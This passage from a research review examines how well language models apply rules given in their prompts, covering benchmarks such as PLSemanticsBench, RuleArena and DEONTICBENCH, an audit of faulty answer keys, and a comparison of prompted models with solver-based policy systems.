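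A model that couldn't read the notation would also fail, so Thimmaiah and colleagues first had the models match formal rules to plain descriptions, and descriptions to rules, with five choices per question. The wrong choices were mostly closely related rules. Most models were nearly perfect, even with the swapped rules. Only Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o mini did noticeably worse, scoring 80% to 90% when matching descriptions to fine-grained rules.

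Llama 3.3 could evidently recognise a rule that plus means minus and still compute 7 + 2 as 9. However, matching one rule to one description is easier than applying dozens of rules while running a program. The check makes misreading an unlikely explanation for the errors, but it doesn't show that the prior caused all of them.

With ordinary meanings, adding the rules improved the reasoning models' accuracy in 11 of the 14 comparisons, by 5 to 16 points. Some of the gain may come from rules that specify details a C programmer wouldn't assume, such as new variables starting at 0. When the four ordinary models had to answer immediately, adding the rules lowered their accuracy by 3 to 21 points. Apparently, a long list of formal rules can interfere when a model can already predict fairly well what the program does.

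The standard rules raised DeepSeek-Llama 70B's score by 8 or 9 points, but with the swapped rules it scored 2%. A gain from adding rules that agree with what the model learned is therefore poor evidence that it will apply rules that contradict it.

### Longer programs and complete traces

Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly made a mistake with swapped meanings on the short programs, so at least one model from 2025 could override its habits there. Thimmaiah and colleagues tested the three best models on two harder sets. One contains 165 translated solutions to programming-contest problems, with a median of 106 lines. The other contains 165 programs that software generated at random, with a median of 794 lines and deeply nested loops and conditions. Ranges in the table cover the coarse and fine rules:

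| Programs | Model | No rules | Standard | Swapped | Unknown symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | QwQ 32B | 82% | 82–83% | 4–31% | 61–63% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 94% | 95–96% | 65–76% | 86–90% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% | 85–87% | 91–93% |
| Generated | QwQ 32B | 16% | 15–16% | 0% | 1–3% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 57% | 51–55% | 14–17% | 23% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 69% | 26–39% | 47–49% |

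On the generated programs, supplying the standard rules no longer helped, and swapping their meanings lowered Gemini's score by 30 to 43 points. Gemini still got 53% to 71% of the individual variables right, but a single wrong variable makes the whole answer incorrect. In the statistical analysis, errors were associated mainly with deeply nested loops in the short programs and with the number of assignments in the generated ones.

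In another task, models had to identify which rules apply to a single statement, and in what order. Swapping the meanings of symbols lowered scores on this task by at most 28 points. With chain of thought and the coarse rules, GPT-4o mini fell from 57% to 46%, while its score for final values fell from 78% to 2%. Finding the right rule for a symbol seems to be easier than computing with it, although some statements in this task, such as declarations, contain no swapped symbols.

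The hardest task was to write out the whole run of a short program, listing every rule applied and the value of every variable after each step. Seven of the eleven models never succeeded, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 35%. A single error fails the whole run, so a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete only about 36% of runs at the median length of 20 steps. Gemini did no worse here with swapped meanings than with standard ones, so its low score reflects the number of steps rather than what it had learned in training.

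### Familiar answers in newer models

Reasoning models also fall back on familiar solutions outside programming. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered competition mathematics problems and well-known puzzles so that the usual method no longer worked. The models often overrode a clearly stated condition and followed the usual method. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored between 90% and 100% on questions about causes when the prompt agreed with what they had learned, but the paper describes cases of conflict as more challenging.

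The clearest evidence on models from 2026 comes from *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on Chinese civil cases from around 2021, when a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes. A court that hears a case in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016 must usually apply the old law. All nine models scored above 70% on cases governed by the new law and below 25% on cases governed by the old one. Most errors came from applying the new code to events that predated it.

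The models had the knowledge they needed. When asked directly, they identified whether a provision belonged to the old or the new law 88% to 100% of the time, and they correctly answered more than 80% of questions about when each law applies. Hints about timing helped some models much more than others. A weak hint raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 24% to 42% at high reasoning effort, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's only from 1% to 11% at maximum effort. More reasoning did not always help either. Qwen3-30B scored 29% without its thinking mode and 2% with it.

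This conflict differs somewhat from the one in PLSemanticsBench because the model had to choose the governing law instead of receiving it as a rule to follow. A closer example is a customer disputing a December charge after an airline changes its fees in January. If the prompt includes both fee tables, it should also state which dates each one covers, though Claude's score suggests that a reminder may not be enough.

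### Rules made wrong on purpose

The studies so far changed rules to see whether models would follow them. Biswas, Pedrielli and Candan (2026), in *Causality by Abstraction*, corrupted rules to see whether the answers would get worse. Their system, ruleXplain, has GPT-4.1 extract rules from the inputs and outputs of a simulator. One simulator turns two testing rates, for people with and without symptoms, into daily infections. A rule it learned from this data is:

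□[0,14] (Low(X_s) ∧ SlowRise(X_a)) → ◇[15,29] InitialGrowth(Y)

The box means "throughout" and the diamond means "at some time". In words, if testing of people with symptoms stays low from day 0 to day 14 while testing of people without symptoms rises slowly, infections start to grow at some time between days 15 and 29.

To validate the rules, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a target infection curve and asked for testing rates that would produce it. They then ran those rates through the simulator and compared the result with the target. They labeled the inputs and outputs only as X and Y in the prompts, so the model had little chance to use what it had learned about epidemics.

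The curves were furthest from the target without rules and came much closer with the learned rules. Adding example data to the rules helped slightly in the epidemic simulator, but made the results less flexible in a simulator of a supermarket's electricity use. The rules don't account for the whole fit, because the peaks and declines came at about the right time even without them. Biswas and colleagues attribute this timing to parts of the simulation that they held constant.

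The test with wrong rules used two new target curves. In the corrupted version of the rule above, testing of people with symptoms spikes and testing of people without symptoms stays low, but the predicted growth in infections is unchanged. The paper describes changing some of the relationships, but the conditions differ in all six printed rules. With the corrupted rules, infections were much further from the targets in both timing and size.

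GPT-4.1 therefore seems to have used the content of the rules, not just reacted to text that looked like a rule. But the paper presents these comparisons as graphs without accuracy figures, and the test with wrong rules covers only one model and one simulator. The test also doesn't show whether wrong rules are worse than none, because the prompts without rules had a different target curve.

### When a model applies a bad rule

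A model that follows its rules will also follow the mistakes in them, including those made when someone turns expert knowledge into formal rules. Suppose a clerk types an airline's baggage limit as 2.3 kg instead of 23 kg. A model that applies the rule charges almost every passenger for excess baggage, while one that relies on what it learned in training may get most cases right. But the second model would also ignore a genuine new limit of 10 kg. Neither behaviour is safe in general. Ideally, the model would apply the rule and warn that it looks odd.

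Models rarely give such warnings, at least about medical evidence. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took questions about clinical trials and replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a poison. Nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly drew the same conclusions as they had from the original trials. One model reinterpreted a SIM card as some flat, possibly absorbable material. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, replacing the treatment raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model.

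The models were given trial reports rather than rules and were asked what the studies showed, so a literal answer isn't clearly wrong. But most answers failed to warn that the evidence was implausible. Mo and colleagues also tried having another model flag the implausible evidence first. Two small models then mentioned the problem more often but still tended to follow the evidence. It may be better to send such warnings to a person than to the model answering the question.

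In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) altered dates, jurisdictions and exceptions in source texts for questions about European Union law, and made comparable changes to medical texts. The prompt allowed models to disregard material that seemed misleading, but they still relied too much on the altered legal texts, and larger models did so more. Their training to follow instructions may be part of the reason. Errors in a legal text are also harder to spot than a poison in a drug trial. Some of these changes would probably fool a lawyer who had only the altered text, so it helps to check the source before putting it in the prompt.

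In PLSemanticsBench, by contrast, models ignored rules that they had been told to trust. This may be because the tasks differ in how often the model has to resist a habit. To accept a report that a bowling ball lowers blood pressure, the model has to draw only one unusual conclusion, and the report states the results that support it. When the rules swap the meaning of the plus sign, the model has to override one of its strongest habits at every step. This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it directly.

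A firmer prompt may help when a model ignores rules. *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026) uses one that tells the model to trust the supplied text over its prior knowledge, to apply rules "AS GIVEN, even if they seem strange", and not to add corrections or disclaimers based on its training. This suits an unusual rule that someone has checked, but with the 2.3 kg limit it would remove any chance of a warning.

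### From programs to policies

Ordinary rule books also redefine familiar terms, as the swapped-symbol tests do. A contract may define "day" as a business day, and an insurer may define "accident" more narrowly than most people would. A model that uses the everyday meaning instead makes the same kind of mistake as one that treats a plus sign as addition after the prompt has redefined it. PLSemanticsBench suggests that this risk grows with the number of steps. It also suggests that an unfamiliar term with a clear definition may be safer than a familiar word with a new meaning, although none of these studies tested this with a real contract.

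In other ways, the programs are a poor guide. No policy reverses twelve basic symbols at once, and few decisions about a fee or a refund take hundreds of steps, so a model that fails on swapped operators might still apply a four-line refund policy without trouble. Running a program also requires no judgement about the facts, whereas a doctor may have to decide whether a patient is "fit for surgery", and a judge whether a delay was "reasonable".

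Rajput and colleagues found a similar gap between artificial and real rules. Training raised their small model's score to nearly 99% on made-up payment policies, but its score on 36 short questions about real insurance, policy and contract rules stayed at 50%. A slower version, which processed the facts, the rules and each possible answer together, scored 86% on those questions. The result comes from one small model and few questions, but it suggests that success on generated rules may not carry over to real ones.

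An organisation can run a small version of the changed-rule test on its own policy. The airline could lower the limit in the prompt from 23 kg to 18 kg and ask about bags that weigh 20 kg. If the answers don't change, the model isn't using the limit in the prompt. If they do change, the test has still covered only one number in one rule, so exceptions and definitions need separate tests.

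## Benchmarks built on real rule books

RuleWorld's invented rules keep a model from relying on what it already knows, but nobody uses them to decide real cases. An airline's actual policy is longer than these rules, mixes tables with prose and leaves some things unstated. Several benchmarks therefore use rules from real organisations and score models on applying them. These benchmarks always give the model the rules, so they have no ungrounded baseline. Their scores measure how reliable a model is when it has the rules, but not how much the rules helped. A model that gets 60% of tax cases right with the official forms in its prompt might have scored 5% or 55% without them.

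### Baggage fees, taxes and basketball trades

*RuleArena* (2024) covers American Airlines' baggage fees, US income tax, and player transactions in the National Basketball Association (NBA). It has only 95 rules, but one rule can be an entire fee table, and the rules in a prompt can reach 20,000 tokens. The 816 problems get harder as passengers bring more bags, taxpayers need more forms, or trades involve more teams and players. For fees and taxes, the researchers generated random cases and wrote programs to compute the answers. For basketball, people who know the NBA's rules wrote both the cases and the answers.

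One airline problem includes a bag that measures 36 × 14 × 14 inches and weighs 98 lb:

| Step | Correct working | Model's working |
|---|---|---|
| Add the dimensions | 64 inches | 64 inches |
| Fee for a bag over 62 inches | $30 | $30 |
| Fee for a bag over 70 lb | $200 | $200 |
| Combine the two fees | Only the higher one applies: $200 | $200 + $30 = $230 |

The ordinary fee for checking a bag is extra. The model found both surcharges and summed them correctly, but it missed the instruction not to add them together. Other failures come from choosing the wrong rule. In one basketball case, a team below the league's salary cap could pay a new player about $8.0 million in the first year, but the model applied a similar exception for other teams, which allows $12.8 million. Some failures are arithmetic errors, as when a model calculated 24% of $146,144 as $35,094.56, which is $20 too much.

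The rules that models missed most often were mainly ones that apply only in some cases, such as the fee for oversized bags. The rules they most often applied wrongly tended to combine two earlier results. A single mistake is enough to make the total wrong. With one solved example in its prompt, GPT-4o used 89% of the rules it needed on the hardest tax problems and correctly applied 98% of the rules it used, but none of its final answers was right.

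Without a solved example, three of the six models scored as follows on easy, medium and hard problems:

| Model | Airline | Basketball | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2%, 0%, 0% | 40%, 26%, 24% | 42%, 7%, 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4%, 0%, 1% | 38%, 40%, 28% | 32%, 2%, 0% |
| o1-preview | 54%, 37%, 21% | 44%, 47%, 24% | 72%, 28%, 19% |

o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was far ahead on fees and taxes but not on basketball. One solved example raised its airline scores to 63%, 55% and 46%, and GPT-4o's to 32%, 16% and 5%. When GPT-4o wrote a short program to do the calculation, its scores on the easy and medium airline problems rose further, to 44% and 33%. Arithmetic therefore explains some of the errors, but not most of them.

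*RuleArena* also separates the effect of irrelevant rules from that of prompt length, which RuleWorld could not do because more rules always meant a longer prompt. The researchers added either irrelevant tax forms or the same amount of meaningless filler to the easiest tax problems. The forms lowered accuracy markedly, while the filler made little difference. For these models, at least, distracting rules caused the trouble with large rule sets, not prompt length.

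Turning a clear table into separate rules does not always improve results. Rewriting the tables as if-then sentences had little effect on the airline scores, and three of the five models tested lost 9 to 11 points on the easiest tax problems.

### A mistake in the answer key

Much newer scores, for the tax problems only, come from Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, who audited nine benchmarks for errors. They found that the program behind the tax answers skips a step. The official form says to subtract credits from the tax and to enter zero if the result is negative. The two calculations are:

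- **Original key:** (tax − credits) + other taxes − payments
- **Official form:** max(0, tax − credits) + other taxes − payments

In one case, the tax is $7,102 and the credits are $8,192, which leaves −$1,090. The other taxes exceed the payments by $703. The original answer key adds these two amounts and gets a refund of $387. Under the form's rules, the negative amount becomes zero, so the taxpayer owes $703. A model that followed the form was marked wrong.

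Xiao and Cai corrected this step and rescored the same answers from three models:

| Model | Right by original key | Right by corrected key | Failures that became passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 of 300 (70%) | 224 (75%) | 16 of 91 (18%) |
| GPT6 Luna | 241 of 300 (80%) | 261 (87%) | 20 of 59 (34%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 of 300 (65%) | 220 (73%) | 25 of 105 (24%) |

All three models did far better than o1-preview, which got 119 of the 300 right in 2024, though none of them is its developer's strongest model. Nair and colleagues report tax scores of at most 10% for four open models, but those models' replies averaged under 30 tokens, which leaves little room to work through a tax form.

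The correction changes 3 of the 100 easy answers, 11 of the medium ones and 13 of the hard ones. If the 2024 tests used the same key, o1-preview's score on the hard problems could rise from 19% to 32% at most, and GPT-4o's from zero to 13%, so both models were still poor at this task. For the newer models, the same mistake in the key accounts for 18% to 34% of the recorded failures. This share tends to grow as models improve, because they make fewer errors while those in the key remain.

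Some of the remaining failures may also be due to flaws in the benchmark. In 21 tax cases, the answer key relies on a minimum for self-employment earnings that the supplied forms do not fully state. In the airline problems, some tickets include free bags with a higher weight allowance, but the rules don't specify which of a passenger's bags get it. Xiao and Cai describe a first-class passenger whose total is $1,019 if the allowance goes to items 2 and 3, and $949 if it goes to items 2 and 5. The answer key uses the cheaper allocation, as most passengers would, but the task instructions don't call for the lowest price.

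Nair and colleagues had noticed the same ambiguity, and their solver found two or three admissible answers for 94 of the 300 airline problems, though some of those answers may give the same total. A model with a low airline score from 2024 may therefore have been marked wrong for answers that followed every written rule. A solved example may have helped partly by showing the models how the answer key allocates free bags.

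The worst fault was in LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks that includes computing a tax bill. Its scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. It also rejected every answer when the correct amount was zero. Fixing both faults raised the three models' scores from 8 or 9 right answers out of 96 to between 87 and 91, so roughly nine in ten of each model's recorded failures were scoring errors.

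Faults can also make models look better than they are. The scoring program for ConditionalQA, a benchmark of questions about policy documents, left out questions for which it found no prediction. Counting them as failures lowered Gemma's score from 58% to 47%. In a workplace benchmark, an agent has to tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. Replies with the right cost but the wrong answer about the budget still earned full credit.

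Xiao and Cai also tested the effect of including such errors in a prompt. OpenExempt, a benchmark on bankruptcy law, supplies some intermediate amounts as solved steps, and some of these are too low. They adapted 69 of its cases and asked three models how much property the law would leave unprotected from creditors. Haiku got 50 right with the original amounts, 68 with corrected ones and 69 with none. The other two models also got all 69 right without the amounts. Worked steps can therefore lower accuracy when they contain mistakes and the model can apply the law itself.

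The audit doesn't give an error rate for policy benchmarks in general. Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks whose materials they could inspect, checked some of them only in part, and relied on language models for much of the reading. They also collected only one answer per case from each model.

### Direct answers and Prolog programs

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on deontic rules, which set out obligations, permissions and prohibitions. In each task, a model receives the relevant rules and the facts of a case, and either answers directly or writes a Prolog program that a solver runs. Of the tasks, 5,314 are yes/no questions about state housing law. The others concern federal tax, immigration appeals and the airline fees from RuleArena.

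Dou and colleagues report results only for small sets of hard cases. The next table covers three of the eight general-purpose models. The figures for tax amounts and airline fees are percentages of correct answers. The others are macro-F1 scores out of 100, where random guessing between two answers would score about 50.

| Model | Method | Tax amounts | Airline fees | Claims about tax law | Immigration | Housing |
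|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Direct | 34 | 38 | 60 | 53 | 21 |
| | Prolog | 44 | 19 | 32 | 49 | 40 |
| | Prolog with examples | 15 | 91 | 30 | 49 | 43 |
| GPT-5.1 | Direct | 16 | 28 | 54 | 72 | 18 |
| | Prolog | 44 | 40 | 20 | 66 | 41 |
| | Prolog with examples | 33 | 52 | 29 | 61 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Direct | 41 | 6 | 70 | 7 | 32 |
| | Prolog | 22 | 6 | 44 | 63 | 45 |
| | Prolog with examples | 22 | 86 | 29 | 63 | 43 |

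Neither direct answers nor Prolog was better overall. Direct answers did best on claims about tax law for seven of the eight models, while Prolog did better on housing for all eight. On airline fees, all eight did better with Prolog and solved examples than with direct answers, but seven did worse with Prolog when they had no examples. The examples evidently mattered more than the use of Prolog, and the models never got any for direct answers. The examples may also have shown how to allocate free bags, which the rules don't specify.

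Dou and colleagues ran o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every task using Prolog and marked a case as potentially hard if any of those runs failed. Reviewers then removed ambiguous cases. Because the hard cases were chosen from those on which Prolog had failed, Prolog looks worse on them than it would on a random sample, especially with those three models.

The sets are also small. There are 35 hard cases on tax amounts, and the margins of error are around 15 points either way. Testing on different cases could easily reverse many of the differences in the table.

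All eight models' direct housing scores were between 17 and 32, well below what guessing would achieve. Perhaps the models share a misreading of the statutes, or some of the expected answers are wrong. Xiao and Cai did not check the housing or airline tasks. They found faults in 20 of 618 reference programs for the tax and immigration tasks, but did not establish that any final answer was wrong. One program counted a taxpayer's father twice and left out the taxpayer, so its total was correct only by accident.

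When o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed every attempt at a case using Prolog, the main cause of error varied by subject. In housing law, more than 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. On tax amounts, the most common problem was misstating the facts, such as whether someone was a dependent. For airline fees, most errors were numerical, a category that includes the allocation of free bags. Better arithmetic would therefore do little for a housing office, and a tax office would gain most from checking the facts before applying the rules.

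When Dou and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort on the tax amounts, accuracy didn't consistently improve and sometimes fell. With only 35 cases, this is weak evidence that effort makes no difference, but it suggests that a higher setting can't be assumed to help without testing.

LegalBench's tax questions come from the same source as these tax amounts, yet the models in the audit scored above 90% on LegalBench's questions. Those models are newer, and LegalBench accepts any answer within about 10% of the correct amount. Dou and colleagues allow an error of one dollar and report only the hard cases. Readers who don't check such details can find support for almost any view of how well models handle tax law.

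### Exceptions, long chains and scattered facts

Yu and colleagues built RuleWeaver, the source of the refund policy with three provisions, from simple rules in government reports, contracts, how-to guides and book summaries. A language model then made each rule more complicated in five rounds, for example by adding conditions or exceptions, so the resulting rule book is only partly real. Each of the 96 questions requires five rules, which the model being tested has to find among 200.

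GPT-5.5 scored highest when all five rules came from the same kind of document, with 54 of 100 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest when they came from different kinds, with 50. The scoring checklist covers the reasoning as well as the conclusion, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that half the answers were right. On average, the 11 models passed the check on the final answer 36% of the time. They usually cited rules in the required format and rarely added outside facts, but only 14% of answers passed the check on following the chain from one rule to the next.

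Even among answers that cited all five relevant rules, 66% failed the check on the final answer. Average scores fell from 68 points on questions with two-step chains to 31 on those with four-step chains.

These results probably understate what the models can do, because Yu and colleagues turned off reasoning modes where they could. Another language model wrote the questions and the reference reasoning, and a valid answer whose reasoning differs from the reference could lose points. The automatic judge agreed fairly well with human graders, though less closely than the graders agreed with each other.

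*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that are closer to office work. The model acts as an agent that can search files and run code, and the facts of each case are scattered across spreadsheets, logs and messages. The 240 cases cover tax, databases, cybersecurity, software policy, procurement and games. A wrong answer scores zero, and a right answer scores up to 100 depending on the quality of the reasoning.

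GPT-6.1-Sol, the best of 11 models, averaged 55 when it had to find the rules in the original documents and 60 when it received a checked list of the rules and how they depend on one another. Choosing the wrong rules was the first decisive error in 55% of the model's failures. The list added only 5 points because an agent that gets past its first mistake can still make another. In one game, for example, a protective spell ends the first time it is triggered. Qwen3.8-Flash found that rule but treated the spell as still active, so its answer was wrong.

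The average score across all the models fell from 77 on cases with up to three rules to 24 on those with 14 or more. Other factors also affected scores. Tax cases had 12 rules on average and database cases had 14, yet GPT-6.1-Sol scored 86 on tax and 25 on databases when it worked from the original documents. Models may have learned more about US tax than about the database rules, but testing this would require a baseline without the documents. Yuan and colleagues tested no Claude model and only Flash versions of Gemini, so other current systems may do better.

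Some organisations have a rule book but few past cases to learn from. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Rule Knowledge-Driven Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Xu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) studies emergency response, where incidents are rare and often confidential. Its benchmark, RULER, contains 32,000 questions generated from about 1,000 expert-selected rules. The five models tested were reliable on questions that required remembering or applying one rule, but none scored above 5.4 out of 10 on questions that required several.

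A method that generates and scores possible reasoning steps raised this to 7.7. It uses the rules to generate 12,000 training examples without human labels. Rules can therefore partly make up for missing cases, at least when used to train a system. This result is weaker evidence about rules in a prompt, because one of RULER's three tests is about recalling rules rather than reading them.

### From benchmarks to systems in use

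Putting a written policy in the prompt is already the dominant way to have a model judge texts against written criteria, according to Nair and colleagues. They cite a 2025 paper on content moderation by Palla and colleagues, which calls the approach "policy-as-prompt" in its title, and name two families of safety filters that use it, gpt-oss-safeguard and Granite Guardian. But none of the benchmarks above provides an error rate for a system in use, and Xiao and Cai did not measure how the faults they found affect such systems.

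*RuleArena* mentions a real case in which a Canadian airline had to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed. The case shows that wrong answers can cost money, but not how often they occur or whether the chatbot had the right policy in its prompt.

A benchmark score could understate how well a model would perform for a given organisation. Hard cases make up much of these tests, whereas most passengers at a check-in desk have one ordinary bag. The models that Nair and colleagues tested classified 95% to 96% of situations correctly when the prompt contained a short workplace conduct policy.

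A score could also be too optimistic, because benchmarks usually supply every fact that a decision requires, while customers often leave some out. *RGDT-Bench* (2026) includes a basketball trade in which the facts omit one team's total salary. The model treated the total as below the salary cap and wrongly approved the trade, whereas a person would probably have asked for the missing figure.

An airline can get a better estimate by testing its prompt on a few hundred of its own past cases, including some with missing facts. When the model's answer differs from the recorded decision, someone should check both against the policy, because the recorded decision may be wrong.

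## Rules in the prompt compared with rules run by a solver

A model with an airline's policy in its prompt has to find the facts in the customer's message and apply the policy to them. In another design, the model only finds the facts and a solver applies the policy, much as RLIE's combiner decides from verdicts that a language model supplies. Nair and colleagues at IBM compared the two designs directly, using a system they call Policy-as-Logic.

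### Ana's bag again

Policy-as-Logic has four steps:

1. A language model translates the written policy into formal rules, once. It also lists the facts that the rules need, such as the weight of each bag.
2. For each case, a model fills in this list from the customer's message. It gets the list but not the policy.
3. Software turns the completed list into logical facts and instantiates the rules with them.
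4. A solver derives the decision, and software converts it into an answer, such as a sum in dollars.

The formal rules are in answer set programming, a logic language that allows defaults. The baggage policy could look like this:

```
overweight(B) :- weight(B, W), W > 23.
exempt(P) :- gold(P).
owes_fee(P, B) :- checks(P, B), overweight(B), not exempt(P).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and "not exempt(P)" holds when the solver can't derive that P is exempt. Writing the rule this way avoids both problems of the strict fee rule, because adding an exemption takes one line and nobody has to prove that Ben isn't a gold member.

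Suppose Ana writes that her case is about 26 kilos and that she has the gold card. The model extracts weight(bag1, 26), checks(ana, bag1) and gold(ana). The solver derives that the bag is overweight and that Ana is exempt, so the fee rule doesn't apply and she pays nothing. Some errors are now impossible, but others remain:

| Error | Policy in the prompt | Policy run by a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooking the gold exception | Possible in any case | Impossible if the program contains the exception |
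| Treating 26 as less than 23 | Possible | Impossible |
| Deciding differently on a second run | Possible | Only if the extracted facts differ |
| Misreading the weight or missing the gold card | Possible | Possible |
| Mistranslating the exception | Doesn't arise if the prompt has the original text | Affects every gold member |

The default in the last rule can also hide a missing fact. If the model misses the gold card, the solver fails to derive that Ana is exempt and charges her, without reporting that a fact is missing. The derivation contains no logical mistakes, but a clerk who checks the list of facts can at least see that gold(ana) isn't there.

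Small extraction errors can have large effects. Granite 4.1 8B, the smallest model in the study, recorded a flight from Wuhan to Portland as a domestic US route, so the solver calculated a charge of $2,249 instead of $2,314. In a tax case, Granite copied receipts of $29,314 as $29,114, and that $200 error changed the final amount by $1,956.

### Scores in four domains

Nair and colleagues used all 816 problems from RuleArena and 300 workplace messages that a model had to classify as safe or unsafe under a human-resources (HR) policy. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. The prompt columns show the better result from prompts with and without a solved example, except for HR, which was tested only without one.

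| Model | Airline: prompt | Airline: solver | Tax: prompt | Tax: solver | Basketball: prompt | Basketball: solver | HR: prompt | HR: solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38 | 100 | 10 | 31 | 25 | 48 | 95 | 96 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7 | 94 | 7 | 31 | 39 | 50 | 96 | 94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 97 | 3 | 31 | 32 | 49 | 96 | 97 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1 | 61 | 0 | 31 | 32 | 36 | 96 | 93 |

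The solver did better in all twelve comparisons on RuleArena, by 4 to 90 points. On the HR messages, it was ahead for two models and behind for the other two, never by more than three points.

A language model also reworded every case in six ways: lengthening it, paraphrasing it, adding a distraction, adding misleading context, making the tone cheerful, and making the tone frustrated. A further check tested whether the meaning had stayed the same. With the solver, rewording lowered accuracy by at most 7 points. With the policy in the prompt, GPT-OSS's accuracy on airline fees fell from 38% to 27%, and from 37% to 17% when the prompt also included a solved example.

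The tax results are harder to explain. GPT-OSS, given a solved example, got 29% of the easy tax problems right in their original wording but none of the reworded ones. The cheerful tone of the rewordings is unlikely to have caused such a large drop. The reworded problems still contained the facts, since the same model extracted them for the solver almost as well as before. Perhaps the new format caused errors in the prompted models' answers or in the software that read them.

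The abstract also reports about a tenfold reduction in tokens. This holds for airline fees, where a case took 1,175 tokens instead of 11,684 because the model no longer had to process the policy each time. For tax, the reduction was a little over twofold, and for the short HR policy, the solver method used nearly twice as many tokens as the prompt.

### Was the prompt given a fair chance?

The prompted models gave short replies, averaging 63 to 67 tokens on airline fees and 25 to 28 on tax. When the same models only had to extract facts for the solver, they averaged 280 tokens on airline fees and 606 on tax. The counts don't show whether an instruction, a limit or the models' own tendencies kept the replies short. GPT-OSS is trained to reason before it answers and may have done so in text that the count leaves out, which would help explain its lead on airline fees.

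Giving a model more room to reason can greatly improve its score. In *Intermediate Languages Matter*, Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025) raised DeepSeek-R1's output limit from 2,048 to 20,480 tokens on two sets of logic problems. Its best score rose from 82% to 99% with chain of thought and from 58% to 97% with a plain prompt.

Some direct evidence also suggests that a prompted model can handle airline fees. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 scored 86% on DEONTICBENCH's hard airline cases with the policy in the prompt. But *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou and colleagues) reported only 28% for the same model on those cases, and in *DAR* GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% and six open models scored 2% to 19%. It isn't clear why GPT-5.1's two scores differ so much. They do suggest that prompting can achieve more than Nair and colleagues' 38%, and that the result depends heavily on the set-up.

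The solver method had two other advantages. First, Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model than the four being tested, translated the policies, so even Granite's 61% depends partly on Opus's reading of the airline's rules. The study didn't have Opus answer the cases directly or put Opus's formal rules in the smaller models' prompts, either of which would show how much the solver itself adds. Second, in some airline problems, the policy doesn't settle which bags travel free. For these, Nair and colleagues instructed the solver to choose the cheapest option, as the answer key does, but the benchmark's prompts don't include this instruction.

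They also compare their results with "policy-as-code", in which a model writes a new program for every case, and report 40% as its best airline score. That figure comes from DEONTICBENCH's hard cases without solved examples. With examples, o3 reached 91% on the same cases, so translating the policy only once may improve cost and ease of checking more than accuracy.

The solver's lead on airline fees is probably real, since a solver compares weights and adds surcharges without error. But a current model would very likely narrow that lead if it had time to reason and the convention about free bags in its prompt.

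Models can also use software and still make the decision themselves. *DAR* let them search the rules in a file and run Python for the arithmetic. With the better of the two main set-ups, GPT-5.2's score on hard tax problems rose from 30% to 60%, but Qwen3.5-35B's fell from 34% to 11%. Many of the open models' failures in that set-up happened because they ran past a ten-minute limit, so a longer limit might have helped them.

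### Four models, one tax score

With the solver, all four models got 58% of the easy tax problems right, 28% of the medium ones and 7% of the hard ones. Models that differ so much in size should make different numbers of extraction errors, as they did on airline fees. Their identical scores at every level suggest that the failures come from something the models shared, most likely the translated tax policy.

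This is an inference from the scores. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translated policies, but they don't trace the tax failures to one. The fault that Xiao and Cai found in RuleArena's answer key can't explain most of these failures, because it affects only 27 of the 300 answers and the solver got 207 wrong. Basketball may have a similar ceiling, since the three larger models all scored 41% on the hardest trades.

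A fault of this kind is worse than a prompted model's mistake in one way: it recurs in every case of the same type, no matter how good the extraction becomes. But it is easier to repair, because someone who finds a missing line in the program can add it and rerun every past case. Editing one line cannot correct how a prompted model reads a tax form.

### Why matters of judgement gain less

Nair and colleagues distinguish knowledge-based criteria, which are matters of record, from belief-based criteria, which call for judgement. For a bag fee, extracting the facts is mostly copying, and the hard part is combining them correctly. For the HR policy, the hard part is extracting the facts. One rule bars employees from working under the influence of drugs or alcohol, and its formal version classes a message as unsafe if it shows someone doing so. The model has to decide whether it does, and the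 solver only returns that verdict. Granite, for instance, flagged a reminder that using vape pens before meetings violates the policy, apparently because the reminder mentioned vape pens.

A rough calculation shows how much extraction errors affect the solver's decisions. Suppose a decision depends on five facts, the model extracts each one independently, and any error changes the outcome. If the model gets each fact right 98% of the time, the solver's decision is right about 90% of the time. If accuracy per fact is 85%, which is plausible for matters of judgement, the decision is right only 44% of the time.

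Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, tested a similar design on tasks that need more interpretation. An expert writes an ontology with a rule, a model extracts the facts from a text, and a reasoner (a solver for ontologies) applies the rule. One task is to recognise hearsay, which US courts usually exclude as evidence:

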